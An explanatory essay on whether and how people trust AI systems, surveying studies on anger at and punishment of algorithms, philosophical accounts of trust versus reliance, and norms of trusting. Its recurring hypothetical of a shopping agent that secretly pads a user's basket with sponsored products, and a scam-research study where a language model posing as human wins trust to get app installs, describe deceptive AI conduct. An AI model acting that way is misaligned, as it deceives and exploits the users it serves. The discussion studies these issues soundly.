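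Schniter and colleagues conclude that trust in humans and robots is economically similar but emotionally different. They predicted that social emotions such as anger and gratitude would be weaker with robots, while frustration, which doesn't need another person, would stay the same. Anger was less closely tied to losses with robots than with the human, and the difference was significant when the two robots were taken together.

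But frustration scores fell almost as much as anger scores. The researchers compared frustration between the human group and each robot group separately. Neither difference was significant, though this is weaker evidence than it may seem that frustration was the same. Average anger was also low in every group, between 1.5 and 1.8 out of 5. People may instead have cared a little less about the whole outcome when they were playing with a program.

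The results for guilt are harder to explain that way. The less trustors sent to a human, the guiltier they felt, with a correlation of 0.54. The relationship was weaker, at 0.32, when they sent money to a robot playing for a human. It disappeared when the robot was playing for nobody, so trustors evidently considered whether they were letting a person down.

Studies also differ in when they measure emotions. Delle Foglie and colleagues used facial-expression software to measure people's emotions while they were deciding, and found more anger towards human trustees than towards the machine. Schniter and colleagues asked people how they felt after the money had changed hands. Betrayal aversion concerns the feeling people expect, so a person could refuse to trust a human because she expects betrayal to make her furious, even if it would only mildly annoy her.

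Schniter and colleagues suggest that if robots do provoke less anger, people may stick with an unreliable robot longer than with an unreliable person. That would help when the failures are accidental, like the occasional slips in Perret and colleagues' model of repeated games, but it would hurt Ruth if her agent keeps choosing sponsored products on purpose.

### Punishing an algorithm

People who are less angry at a machine than they would be at a human can still be angry enough to punish it. Eng and Yam, in *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm* (2026), ran a series of experiments on how people respond to wrongdoing by machines. According to Dolan's *We'll pay to get revenge on an algorithm* (2026), the more than 6,000 participants gave up their own money to punish unfair machines as often as unfair humans. To someone who cares only about money, paying to punish a stranger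 makes as little sense as trusting one, and a machine can't even feel the punishment.

Punishing a machine was often less satisfying than punishing a human. In one of the main experiments, people who punished a machine felt less strongly that justice had been done, though two later experiments replicated this only in part. Eng and Yam tested two possible reasons. People may punish to make a wrongdoer suffer or to tell him that he did wrong, and a machine seems a poor target for both. Dolan adds that people felt a stronger sense of justice when the machine sounded hurt or promised to make fairer offers. A customer benefits from the promise if the program then makes fairer offers, but not from the hurt tone, which a company can add cheaply.

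Lima, Cha and colleagues, in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, found a similar tension in two studies with 3,559 people. Participants wanted to punish automated agents, although they didn't credit them with any mental state. They also didn't believe the punishment would deter anyone or give the agents what they deserved. In Strawson's terms, people seem to have a reactive attitude towards something they would regard objectively if asked.

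Eng and Yam's participants used unfairness, not betrayal, as their reason to retaliate. A person can resent a mean offer from someone she never trusted, so the willingness to punish machines doesn't prove that people feel betrayed by them. In other settings, people react to machines more mildly:

- *Algorithmic discrimination causes less moral outrage than human discrimination* (2022) found what its title describes, and also that companies get less credit when an algorithm, and not an employee, reduces gender inequality.
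- Dolan (2026), in *A discriminating algorithm sparks less moral outrage than a human loan officer*, reports that people were more forgiving still once they had read how a lending program learned its bias from historical data.
- *For Me or Against Me?* found in six experiments that people thought an unfavourable decision fairer when it came from AI, because they saw AI as unemotional. Drawing attention to the biases of AI reduced the difference.

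These findings may be compatible with equal punishment. A stingy division of money is unfair whatever the motive, but much of the outrage at a racist loan officer is about his contempt for the applicant, and people don't expect a program to feel contempt. This would explain why people react worse to a machine that delivers bad news if it has a humanlike manner. Yam, Goh and colleagues (2022), in *When your boss is a robot*, found that workers were more spiteful towards robot supervisors that seemed more human. A friendly voice may help a shopping agent win Ruth's trust, but it could also make her angrier when the basket is wrong.

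Whether the anger is justified is a separate question. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the philosopher Carissa Véliz argues that an agent is answerable to other people only if it can recognise their interests and moral claims, and that algorithms can't. If she is right, Ruth should direct her resentment at the company that earns the commissions.

People don't reliably do so. The research on algorithmic discrimination also found them less likely to hold a company legally liable when an algorithm had discriminated than when a person had, which could affect how companies behave. Aimone and colleagues describe an experiment that kept trustors from learning of a betrayal. Trustees betrayed them more often, perhaps because they no longer expected to hurt anyone, and trust then collapsed. If customers resent a padded basket less because a program filled it, the company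 behind the program has one less reason to prevent the padding.

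## Whether a machine can be trusted or only relied on

If the company is the proper target of Ruth's resentment at a padded basket, perhaps it was also the proper target of her trust. Some philosophers go further and say that she never trusted the program, but only relied on it, as she relies on her toaster, and mistook this reliance for trust.

Most philosophers agree that trust is a kind of reliance, but with what Katherine Hawley called "some extra factor". Donati (2024), in *Trust, trustworthiness and the moral dimension in human-AI interactions narrative*, quotes Hawley's example of a precious glass vase. The owner may demand an apology from a friend who carelessly breaks it, but not from a shelf that collapses under it. The calculative account has no extra factor. The philosopher Karen Jones calls such accounts "risk-assessment views" because, on these accounts, we trust anyone we consider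 a low enough risk.

### Goodwill, responsiveness and commitment

Baier thought that trusting someone, unlike merely relying on him, means relying on his goodwill towards us or towards whatever we have left in his care. Hers is a motive-based account, which treats trust as reliance on someone to act from a particular motive. It explains why trust can end in betrayal. If we counted on someone to care and he didn't, he has let us down, whereas if we counted only on his selfishness or habits and he acted differently, we have merely misjudged him.

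But goodwill may not be necessary for trust. A traveller can trust a stranger to give her honest directions without supposing he feels anything for her. Jones at first replied that goodwill could include conscientiousness as well as friendly feeling. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she later worried that so broad a definition made goodwill a "meaningless catchall" for any positive motive, including motives that have nothing to do with the trustor.

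Goodwill doesn't seem to be sufficient either. Suppose a neighbour counts on Ruth to feed his six cats whenever he goes away. She is happy for him to think well of her but minds being counted on. To explain why trust can be unwelcome in this way, Jones proposed in 1996 that a trustor also expects the trustee to be favourably moved by the thought that the trustor is counting on him. She later dropped goodwill and kept this responsiveness. In her 2012 definition, a trustworthy person is competent in the relevant matter and would treat someone's counting on her as a compelling reason to act accordingly. She therefore has to be able to recognise that someone is counting on her, and roughly for what.

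Hawley denied that trust depends on the trusted person's motives. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives her example of a man who misjudges quantities and always brings too much lunch to work. A colleague who lives on his leftovers relies on him but doesn't trust him to feed her, because he has never committed himself to doing so. Now suppose they enjoy eating together, he tells her what he plans to bring tomorrow, and she says how much she is looking forward to it. If he turns up without food, she can reasonably feel betrayed. On Hawley's commitment account, to trust someone to do something is to believe that he has a commitment to do it and to rely on him to meet it.

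Her account also explains distrust, which is more than a lack of trust. Distrusting someone means believing that he has a commitment but not relying on him to meet it. A woman who brings her own sandwiches doesn't distrust a colleague who never offered her lunch, because she doesn't believe he has a commitment to provide it.

It is hard to decide what counts as a commitment. The man with the lunch never said "I promise", and strangers on a railway platform have never agreed not to push each other off it. If every social rule creates a commitment, the idea could become as much of a catchall as goodwill.

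### Three hard cases

The table applies the three accounts to Kant's neighbours, a confidence trickster who relies on his victim's kindness to get her money, and an employee who does her job only because she fears her boss. In each case, the question is whether the person who relies on someone also trusts them.

| Who relies on whom | Goodwill | Responsiveness | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The neighbours on Kant | No | No | No |
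| The trickster on his victim | Yes | Probably | Only if she has promised |
| The boss on the frightened employee | No | No | Yes |

Kant's neighbours, who set their clocks by his walks, are an easy case of reliance without trust. They weren't counting on his kindness, he may not have known what they were doing, and he had never committed himself to being punctual. Suppose, however, that one neighbour told him about it, and he smiled and walked on. If she now expects him to take more care over the time for her sake, then according to Jones's account she trusts him. On Hawley's account, it depends on whether his smile counts as a commitment.

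Holton raised the trickster as a problem for Baier, since the trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without seeming to trust her. Adding responsiveness doesn't obviously help, because a trickster who says he has nobody else to turn to expects his victim to be moved by his dependence on her. The philosopher Zac Cogley suggests that a trustor must believe the trustee *owes* her goodwill, which the trickster doesn't believe. Hawley's account also excludes him, but only until his victim promises to bring the money on Tuesday, because he then relies on her to keep a promise. Perhaps he does trust her to keep it, as a crook may well trust honest people, but he would have no right to feel betrayed if she went to the police instead.

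The accounts disagree most sharply about the employee who works out of fear. Baier did not count reliance on fear as trust. On Hawley's account, the boss can trust the employee, because she has agreed to do the work and her reasons for doing it don't matter. This seems partly right, since the boss could fairly demand an explanation if she stopped. But a boss who knows that only fear keeps her working would have little cause to feel betrayed.

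Motives matter to the betting model as well, because they help the trustor predict when *p* will change. Suppose the frightened employee always does her work properly when her boss is in the office, but only 40 percent of the time when he is away. If he is there five days in six, she does it properly 90 percent of the time overall. A loyal colleague might also manage 90 percent, whether or not the boss is there. Their overall records are the same, but if he goes on holiday for a month, the frightened employee's rate will fall to 40 percent while her colleague's stays at 90. An economist can accept this and still say that motives are only evidence about behaviour. The philosophers disagree with him about whether relying on the frightened employee was ever trust.

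### The case against trusting machines

Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, survey philosophers who think that trust in machines is a category mistake, like asking what a number weighs. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Trust is reliance plus something that makes betrayal, and not only disappointment, a fitting response when it fails.
2. This addition requires a trustee with motives, or one that can have commitments and answer for them.
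3. Machines have no motives and can't have commitments.
4. So nobody can trust a machine. People can only rely on one.

The philosopher Mark Ryan concludes that people should replace the phrase "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI", or drop it. Joshua Hatherley, who applies the argument to medicine, says that we rely on someone when we predict that he will do something, and trust him when we judge that he ought to. According to this argument, a machine that is unaware of anyone's trust can't be obliged to honour it.

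The betting model allows for trust in machines, since Ruth can bet on a program as easily as on a person. Ryan replies that this gives up the distinction between trust and reliance. Defending trust in machines therefore seems to require either crediting them with human qualities or calling reliance "trust", and both are bad options.

Some of these writers also think the word "trust" does harm. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, worries that companies will evade liability by blaming their systems. Matthew DeCamp and Jon Tilburt fear that calling accurate medical software trustworthy will lead people to undervalue doctors. These may be good reasons to avoid the word, but they don't depend on whether machines have motives.

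Another problem is that the premises support only the conclusion that no machine is worthy of trust. Millions of people could still trust one. Durán and Pozzi describe Zholia Alemi, who committed fraud by practising as a psychiatrist for more than 20 years without any medical qualification. Her patients very probably trusted her, even though she wasn't trustworthy. Similarly, if Ruth believes that her agent cares about her, then on Baier's account she trusts it, even if she is badly mistaken.

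Jones didn't rule out trusting a machine. She wrote in 1996 that trust requires something with a will, so machinery can only be relied on, but that "agents, natural or artificial" can be trusted. She counted firms and government bodies as having wills. On her view, whether Ruth's program can be trusted depends on whether it is more like a firm or more like machinery such as a toaster.

### Does trust need a special motive?

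One reply is that philosophers have defined trust too strictly. Nickel (2017), in *Being Pragmatic about Trust*, defends what he calls the unrestrictive view, on which any disposition to rely on another person can count as trust, whatever the reasons behind it. He is writing about people, but if he is right, the first two premises of the argument that machines can only be relied on fail.

Nickel gives the example of a trust game in which Francesca can give George $20, which he can turn into $80 before deciding how much to give back. Francesca expects to get some of it back because she thinks George regards her as an enemy and likes to keep his enemies close. Most philosophers would deny that she trusts him. But Nickel argues that her reasons make no difference if we want to explain how people come to cooperate. If George returns some of the money, the two may go on dealing with each other,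 and if he doesn't, she may look for rules or institutions that would make people like him pay.

Nickel discusses the historical case of the French explorer La Salle, who arrived by canoe at an Illinois settlement with armed men. After some panic, each side held up a calumet, a ceremonial pipe that signalled peace, and the Illinois were soon feeding the visitors by hand. Neither side had much reason to expect goodwill from the other. If trust requires an expectation of goodwill, then either the two sides didn't trust each other, in which case trust doesn't help explain how their cooperation began, or they did expect goodwill, which is implausible.

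Nickel also points out that everyday Dutch and French often use the same words for trust and reliance, so English speakers' sense that the two differ may not be universal. No single discipline has the authority to settle what trust is, in the way that doctors have the authority to say that arthritis is a disease of the joints.

In the end he recommends only a few restrictions. He thinks responsiveness works well as an addition to reliance, as long as it is understood broadly enough to include fear of sanctions and concern for reputation. The frightened employee could then meet this condition, if her boss's reliance on her makes her more careful.

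A program might pass a behavioural version of this test. Suppose Ruth's agent buys the right flour in 70 percent of ordinary weeks, but in 90 percent of weeks when she tells it she is counting on the flour for a wedding cake. The agent would then be more reliable because she had told it she was depending on it. Jones would still ask whether the program had treated her dependence as a reason or whether mentioning a wedding simply makes a careful search more likely, and Ruth couldn't tell which from the purchases alone.

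Nickel's argument about institutions is weaker when applied to machines. Boiler explosions helped bring about inspections and insurance, and we can explain this by saying that people relied on boilers and got hurt. Saying they also trusted the boilers adds nothing to the explanation.

Other philosophers think people should ask which concept of trust would be most useful to have. Astronomers made a similar choice in 2006, when they defined "planet" in a way that excluded Pluto. A concept of trust limited to agents picks out cases in which one party's dependence can motivate the other. A wider concept, such as Nguyen's unquestioning attitude, picks out cases in which people have stopped checking, which is useful to know when they rely on a program. Under the wider concept, Kant's neighbours trusted him once they stopped checking his walk against a clock.

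Either concept could work if everyone used it consistently, but people may mix them up. Ruth might say she trusts her agent because she no longer reads the receipts, and then half expect it to be kind to her.

The wider concept has the advantage of letting people distrust machines. If it makes no sense to trust a program, it makes no sense to distrust one, and all Ruth can say about a biased agent is that she doesn't rely on it. She could say the same about her toaster, which she doesn't rely on to buy flour, without criticizing it.

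### Can a machine have obligations?

Other replies accept that trust requires more than reliance and argue that machines can provide it. Durán and Pozzi describe an argument by Georg Starke and colleagues that starts with a Berlin key, which can't be removed from the lock unless the door is locked. The key helps keep the building secure, so Starke and colleagues count it as an agent in a minimal sense. They think that if a key qualifies, so does an AI system. But this sense of agency is so broad that it's hard to see what the argument proves. Nobody thinks a key owes them anything, and Durán and Pozzi doubt that such minimal agency can support the expectations that go with trust.

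The philosophers Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp take a more promising approach, which *Honesty and Its Limits* (Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward, 2026) summarises. Simion and Kelp define being trustworthy as being disposed to fulfil one's obligations, and they argue that artefacts have obligations of a sort because they have functions. Some functions come from a designer's intentions, and others from an artefact's history, when people keep making something because of what it does. Each function brings norms with it, so a smoke alarm ought to sound when there is a fire, and a good one is disposed to do so.

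We do talk about artefacts in this way, but Nejati-Mehr and colleagues aren't convinced that a tool can have the kind of commitments or obligations that trustworthiness requires. The account also raises the question of whose purposes count. If a company designs a shopping agent to favour sponsored products, an agent that pads Ruth's basket is doing what its designer intended. Simion and Kelp could reply that shopping agents exist because they buy what customers want, and that this function has its own norms. The agent would then have two conflicting sets of obligations, and Ruth would need to know which it is disposed to fulfil.

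In later work on medical AI, Nickel separates what a machine does from who is morally responsible for it. As Durán and Pozzi explain, he thinks a doctor trusts a system when she gives it discretion over something important and expects it to work as it should. For example, she may let it estimate which patients will need intensive care after surgery. Her expectations are about the system, but its makers have the moral obligation to meet them. This account keeps much of the ordinary way we talk about trusting machines without treating software as a moral agent. One could object, however, that the doctor is really trusting the makers.

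### Honesty and the agent's role

Nejati-Mehr and colleagues approach the question through honesty, which AI companies increasingly want their systems to have. They define an honest act as one that gives another party good reason to trust the agent to cooperate in whatever they are doing together. In one of their examples, Connor notices that a draft contract gives him 17 percent of his new partner's profits instead of the agreed 16. He has no duty to check the contract for her, but he points out the mistake, which gives her more reason to trust him.

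They tie honesty to trust, and regard trusting something as a way of treating it as a person, so they conclude that a system can be honest or dishonest only if it is appropriate to treat it as a person. They take no position on whether any AI system meets this condition, but they claim that developers have to be consistent. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, for example, want to make AI safe partly by preventing it from being an agent, so they should describe their proposed system as reliable, like a calculator, and not as honest. Anthropic describes Claude in terms suited to a person, which may be a mistake but is at least consistent with asking whether Claude is honest and whether people can trust it.

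Even if it makes sense to trust such a system, it may be unclear what people can trust it to do. The norms of honesty depend on a speaker's role. A defence lawyer may keep quiet in court about facts that would hurt her client, but a friend who kept quiet about similar facts might be dishonest. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues argue that AI systems have no settled role. People use the same program as a friend, a research assistant, a legal adviser and a therapist, sometimes within one conversation, and developers disagree about what it should be.

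A shop assistant can recommend the shop's own brand without dishonesty, because customers know whom he works for. But a friend who does Ruth's shopping and takes a secret commission from a flour company has cheated her. Whether Ruth's agent has betrayed her or merely tried to sell her something depends on which of the two it resembles, and perhaps nobody has told her which. Hawley's account faces the same difficulty, because the agent's commitments, if it can have any, would depend on its role.

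### An objection from sociology

Philosophers aren't alone in suspecting a category mistake. Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?*, bring together social scientists and roboticists. They argue that trust between people depends on four conditions that people's dealings with robots don't meet:

- Reciprocity: both parties enter into the relationship, and it changes what each may expect of the other.
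- Betrayal: the trustee could take advantage of the trustor for his own gain.
- Deference: the trustor lets the trustee's judgement replace her own.
- Claims: each party can demand proper treatment from the other.

A robot can break down or turn out less capable than its owner thought, but Wacquez and colleagues say it can't betray her. It would also be odd for her to tell it to treat her as she deserves. They suggest that a sociologist could reasonably conclude that roboticists who claim to study trust are studying something else.

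Some of these conditions seem too strict. A patient can trust a surgeon who neither knows nor trusts her, although she may still owe him something, such as not interrupting the operation. Wacquez and colleagues also say that betrayal requires an intention to harm, but someone who blurts out a friend's secret while drunk has betrayed her without meaning to harm her.

Deference is the condition that machines seem most likely to meet. Wacquez and colleagues take it from the philosopher Lars Hertzberg, who wrote that in relying on someone I "remain the judge of his actions", whereas in trusting him I let him be the judge of mine. By that standard, many people in Shaw and Nave's experiments did more than rely on the chatbot, because they gave up their own judgement and adopted its answers. But Hertzberg also thought we can't trust someone in some respects and distrust him in others. This conflicts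 with Hardin's three-place formula, and with the ordinary practice of trusting a friend with a secret but not with a car.

Wacquez and colleagues don't want roboticists to stop using the word "trust". They propose a broader notion, similar to Luhmann's, in which trust is an unreflective way of engaging with a situation and can include machines. They also acknowledge that people project expectations onto robots and may react to a robot's failures much as they would to a person's.

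### What people mean by "trust"

Most people seem to find it natural to talk about trusting AI. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which participants said that "I trust the AI" made sense and sounded natural, but that "I trust the moon" and "I trust the number five" did not. If trusting an AI is a category mistake, people notice it less readily than they do with the moon or a number.

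The comparison doesn't settle much, because an AI system does things for people, unlike the moon or the number five. People also say they trust their brakes, and they may only mean that the brakes work. To find out whether "I trust the AI" means more than that, researchers have to ask what people expect of the system.

Everett and colleagues distinguish performance trust, the belief that a system is capable and reliable, from moral trust, the belief that it is ethical and sincere. There is evidence that people care about both. For example, people strongly distrust autonomous weapons, largely because they see them as less moral than human soldiers, even though the weapons could be more efficient. People don't usually have moral objections to simpler machines such as brakes. But Everett and colleagues point out that someone can judge a machine as if it were a moral agent even if it isn't one.

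The trust people report may also differ from how they act. In a cross-cultural study that Everett and colleagues cite, people reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, but changed their judgements by similar amounts after advice from either. On the betting model, they trusted the two about equally, whereas Baier could say that they relied on both but trusted only the humans.

Donati thinks both sides of the philosophical debate neglect the moral aspect of people's dealings with machines. Calling everything reliance puts a self-driving car that takes children to school in the same category as a thermostat, although only the car makes decisions that could kill them. But accounts that extend trust to machines often remove its moral content. She sketches a position between the two but does not develop it. The car example shows that relying on a machine can matter morally, though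 the reason could be the risk to the children rather than anything the car owes them.

### Trusting someone who doesn't exist

If goodwill is what people look for in a trustee, a machine that convincingly displays it should win their trust. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* while studying scams in which criminals spend weeks befriending people before taking their money. They asked volunteers to text with each of two partners for at least 15 minutes a day over seven days. The volunteers thought both partners were human, but one was a language model.

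Both partners followed an agenda designed to build trust through emotional support. On the last day, each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Twenty-two people completed the study and rated their partners on standard questionnaires.

| Measure | Result | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional trust | Higher for the model | 0.004 |
| Feeling of connection | Higher for the model | 0.020 |
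| Reliability | No clear difference | 0.076 |
| Trust in online communication | No clear difference | 0.085 |
| Overall trust | Higher for the model | 0.007 |

The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two partners were equally trusted. The model did best on the emotional measures. The ratings on the other two measures also favored it, but chance could more easily explain the difference. Of the 22 volunteers, 46 percent (about ten) installed the app that the model recommended, and 18 percent (about four) installed the one that the human recommended.

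Volunteers sent the model 70 to 80 percent of their messages. One described it as a very good listener who made him feel "heard and understood". Some briefly suspected they were talking to a machine, but nearly all of them decided they weren't. After learning that one partner was a model, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified it, though Gressel and colleagues attribute this largely to hindsight.

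The sample was small and came mostly from a university. The model recommended a productivity app and the human recommended a puzzle, so some people may just have preferred to be productive. The researchers had also told the volunteers to keep chatting, which a stranger online can't do.

The human partners in the study were university employees who had six hours of training and befriended the volunteers as part of their jobs. Their goodwill was also a performance, at least at first. The model performed better, or at least more attentively, but the study didn't compare fake goodwill with real goodwill.

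The experiment also doesn't show that people will trust something in this way when they know it is a machine. The volunteers thought they were trusting a person. On Baier's account they did trust, because they relied on goodwill they believed was there, but their trust was misplaced, like that of Alemi's patients. The experiment therefore counts against the idea that trust requires a trustee with real motives, though trust may still require the trustor to believe in them.

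One volunteer's reaction suggests that this belief mattered. After learning the truth, the volunteer wrote, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." The reveal changed neither the messages nor the comfort they had given, so a volunteer who cared only about the partner's behavior would have had no reason to be upset. Gressel and colleagues didn't measure trust again after the reveal, so we don't know how many others felt the same way or how much trust survived.

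In a real scam that uses a language model, the victim could rightly feel betrayed by the people running it, even if the model had no motives. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues describe a swindler, Melanie, who is helpful and cooperative so that she can later steal her victim's money. Each kindness, taken alone, gives the victim some reason to trust her, but her plan to steal from him gives him a reason not to. A gang that uses a language model divides Melanie's work, leaving the kindness to the program and the planning to people.

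A trustor should learn less from a program's kindness than from a person's. A person who listens attentively for a week gives up hours of his time, and people who don't care about us seldom do that unless they want something. His attention is therefore some evidence of goodwill. A program can listen to thousands of people at once for very little money, whatever its owner wants from them. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 54 percent chance that her agent is honest, and then it starts asking kindly about her week. If honest and dishonest agents are equally likely to do this, her estimate should stay at 54 percent. If 98 percent of dishonest agents do it but only 90 percent of honest ones, her estimate should fall to 52 percent.

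## Social norms that tell people to trust

Suppose Ruth's neighbour offers to do her shopping, and she half suspects he will keep the change. She might give him the money anyway, because refusing would be rude. If people often trust for this reason, payoffs and probabilities won't fully predict whom they trust. People may also behave differently when the other party is a program that can't take offence.

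A social norm is a rule that people follow partly because of what they believe about each other. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, use a definition that draws on the work of the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri and combines empirical expectations, which are beliefs about what others do, with injunctive expectations, which are beliefs about what others think one ought to do. People queue for a bus because they expect others to queue and to disapprove of anyone who doesn't. If most families on a street eat at seven but don't care when their neighbours eat, eating at seven is a habit rather than a norm.

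### Trusting against one's own odds

*Trust versus Rationality* (Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer, 2025) argues that people trust strangers largely because they feel they should, even when they expect to lose. In its version of the trust game, a participant can keep $5 or give it to a stranger. If she gives it, it becomes $20, and the stranger either returns $10 or keeps everything.

Participants in two early studies estimated how likely the stranger was to return the money. They also said what chance of winning they would want before staking $5 on a lottery that paid $10.

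| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate that the stranger would return money | 45% | 59% |
| Average chance wanted from the lottery | 62% | 75% |
| Participants whose own two answers favoured trusting | 30% | 30% |
| Participants who trusted | 64% | 56% |
| Strangers who returned money | 79% | 90% |

At least 34 percent of participants in the first study, and 26 percent in the second, trusted a stranger at odds they would have refused in a lottery. By participants' average estimate in the first study, giving away $5 would bring back only $4.50. Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2011) cite such results as evidence against betrayal aversion.

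The bottom row of the table shows that participants were far too pessimistic. Trusting was worth $7.90 on average in the first study and $9.00 in the second, so people who trusted despite their own estimates benefited on average. In other experiments, groups who discussed the decision trusted less than individuals did and earned less as a result.

The betting model is partly right, because people trust more when they expect more back. But Dunning and colleagues found little support for two other explanations, that people trust strangers in order to look good or to create wealth for someone else. People trusted no less when nobody could see their decision, and they were no keener on a coin flip when winning it also paid another person $10.

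Dunning and colleagues prefer the explanation that people trust because refusing would insult the other person. They tested it by requiring some trustees to flip a coin instead of deciding for themselves whether to return money. The coin slightly improved the trustor's chance of getting money back, but the share of participants who trusted fell from 67 to 44 percent. Participants also thought it less rude to keep the $5 from a partner who had to flip a coin, since doing so implied nothing about the partner's character.

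In another experiment, trustors could make the partner flip a coin. According to Medical Xpress (2014), 54 percent trusted the partner to decide, 24 percent kept the money and 22 percent chose the coin. Asking for the coin flip would have suggested that the trustor doubted the partner.

Fear of giving offence can make people easier to exploit. Dunning and colleagues cite research in which clients became less willing to reject financial advisers' advice after the advisers disclosed a conflict of interest. The disclosure should have made clients more willing to reject the advice, but doing so now looked like an accusation.

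### The same payoffs in another game

Dunning and colleagues also compared the trust game with a version of the prisoner's dilemma. In the trust game, each player got $5 if the participant refused to trust, and $10 if she trusted and her partner honoured that trust. If he betrayed her, he got $15 and she got nothing. The prisoner's dilemma had the same payoffs, but the players chose at the same time, and the instructions labelled the choices "Up" or "Down" and "Left" or "Right".

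In this game, a participant who expected her partner to cooperate would earn more by cooperating too, so it was not strictly a prisoner's dilemma, as Dunning and colleagues acknowledge. It was closer to a trust game in which both players move at once. That arguably makes the comparison better, since a selfish participant with the same expectations should make the same choice in both games.

The same students played both games, 121 of them in the first study and 97 in the second.

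| | Trust game | Simultaneous game |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1: expected the partner to behave well | 44% | 39% |
| Study 1: took the risk | 63% | 31% |
| Study 2: expected the partner to behave well | 49% | 34% |
| Study 2: took the risk | 56% | 36% |

In the first study, expectations differed by only 5 percentage points, but behaviour differed by 32. The second study is less clear because its 15-point difference in expectations could explain more of its 20-point difference in behaviour. Participants may have expected better treatment in the trust game because their partner would know, before deciding, that they had trusted him.

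Many students were puzzled when the researchers told them that the two games were largely equivalent, and some rechecked their questionnaires. Other people, who had only read the instructions, thought the simultaneous game resembled poker or roulette and the trust game was more like helping a colleague or giving someone a birthday present.

### A duty as one more preference

An economist can reply that a felt duty to trust is just another preference and add it to the utility function along with guilt and fairness. The first two studies suggest how large that preference would have to be. The average participant's estimate of the odds fell short of the odds she wanted by 17 percentage points in the first study and 16 in the second. With $10 at stake, a duty worth $1.70 or $1.60 in expected winnings would make up the difference.

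This term could represent either pleasure in trusting or discomfort at refusing. Both predict the same choice once the game has started, but different choices about whether to play. Suppose a participant cares about average winnings and can either keep $5 or trust, which she thinks gives her a 45 percent chance of getting $10 back. If trusting gives her $1.70 worth of pleasure, the game is worth $6.20 to her, and she would turn down $5.50 to skip it. If refusing causes her $1.70 worth of discomfort, she will trust, but the game is worth only $4.50. She would then accept $4.75 to avoid being asked, even though she could play and keep the $5.

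The evidence favours discomfort as the explanation for why people trust. The extra tension or guilt people felt about refusing, compared with trusting, explained 13 percent of the variation in their decisions. Their expectations explained 9 percent, and the pleasure of giving explained 6 percent. These figures are modest, and people who have decided to trust may report feelings that justify their decision. But 41 percent of those who trusted said they didn't want to or were ambivalent, while only 18 percent had similar doubts about whether they *should*.

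People avoid requests for charity in the same way. When collectors dressed as Santa Claus asked shoppers outside a Boston store for money, donations rose by 70 percent, but 30 percent more shoppers left by a side door.

Dunning and colleagues take this to mean that trust is an obligation, not a preference. The distinction makes sense in everyday language, but a utility function can include the discomfort of saying no, so an economic model can treat the obligation as a preference.

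The economist's reply explains the difference between the two games less well. The payoffs were the same in both, so a preference about how much money each person ends up with should have had the same effect. The coin-flip experiment raises a similar problem, because the possible payments didn't change when the partner lost his power to decide. Economists could let the duty depend on how people understand the situation, but they would then need a theory of which situations create it.

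### A norm or good manners?

People can feel that they ought to trust even when no social norm requires it. Muldoon, Bicchieri and Xiao, in *Trustworthiness is a social norm, but trusting is not*, tested for such a norm by asking participants what behaviour they expected others to punish. Most participants believed that most people would punish a trustee who failed to return a stranger's or a friend's trust. They didn't expect punishment for someone who refused to trust, even if the other person was a friend.

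Dunning and colleagues' experiments on privacy found a similar difference between trustees and trustors. When nobody could see what people chose, trustees returned money less often, but trustors trusted as much as before. Fear of disapproval seems to keep some trustees honest but doesn't explain why trustors trust. A general norm of trusting would also be hard to sustain, because a cheat could exploit anyone who followed it.

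On the other hand, punishment is a demanding test of whether a norm exists. Few people would pay to punish someone for not saying thank you, but most would agree that the person should have said it. A norm can also become so familiar that people follow it when nobody is watching, just as English speakers say "little green knife" and not "green little knife" without being able to state the rule. When Dunning and colleagues asked participants why they had given their money away, the most common answer was "It's only $5". Some of them had refused to gamble the same amount on a lottery and couldn't explain the difference.

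The evidence is therefore clearer for a felt duty not to insult people than for a norm that others enforce. Dunning and colleagues suggest that such duties may be rational for a community even when they seem irrational for an individual. If everyone in the first study had followed their own estimates, 70 percent would have turned down a bet worth $7.90. In Austria, about 70 percent of ten-year-olds trusted another child with a bag of toys, compared with 27 percent of kindergarteners, so children may learn to trust from the people around them.

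### Sharing with a bot

If people trust strangers because distrust would insult them, they should feel less pressure to trust a machine, just as they felt less pressure to trust the partner who flipped a coin. But Schniter and colleagues' trustors sent robots about as much money as they sent humans, so weaker pressure doesn't always reduce trust. To see what happens to norms, researchers have to study more than a single pair of players.

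*Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms* (Makovi, Sargsyan and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies with 7,917 people. A "helper" could share her money equally with a "beneficiary" who had none, or keep it all. If she kept it, a "punisher" could give up a quarter of his own money to take away half of hers. A "trustor" then saw what the helper or the punisher had done and decided how much money to send that player, as in an ordinary trust game. Bots could play any role except the trustor.

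Eighty-six percent of people shared with a human beneficiary, and 59 percent shared with a bot. The other players also cared less about how people treated bots:

| Response to a human helper | Human beneficiary | Bot beneficiary |
|---|---|---|
| Trustors' money sent if she shared | 68% | 63% |
| Trustors' money sent if she kept everything | 14% | 27% |
| Punishers who punished her for keeping everything | 48% | 27% |

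Sharing with a human raised the trust a helper received by 54 percentage points, while sharing with a bot raised it by only 36. Most of the difference arose because people who didn't share were trusted more when the beneficiary was a bot. The expected fine for keeping everything was also lower with a bot, at about 14 percent of the helper's money compared with 24 percent with a human. People had less reason to punish someone for not sharing with a bot, since doing so raised the trust they received by only 5 points, compared with 21 when the beneficiary was human.

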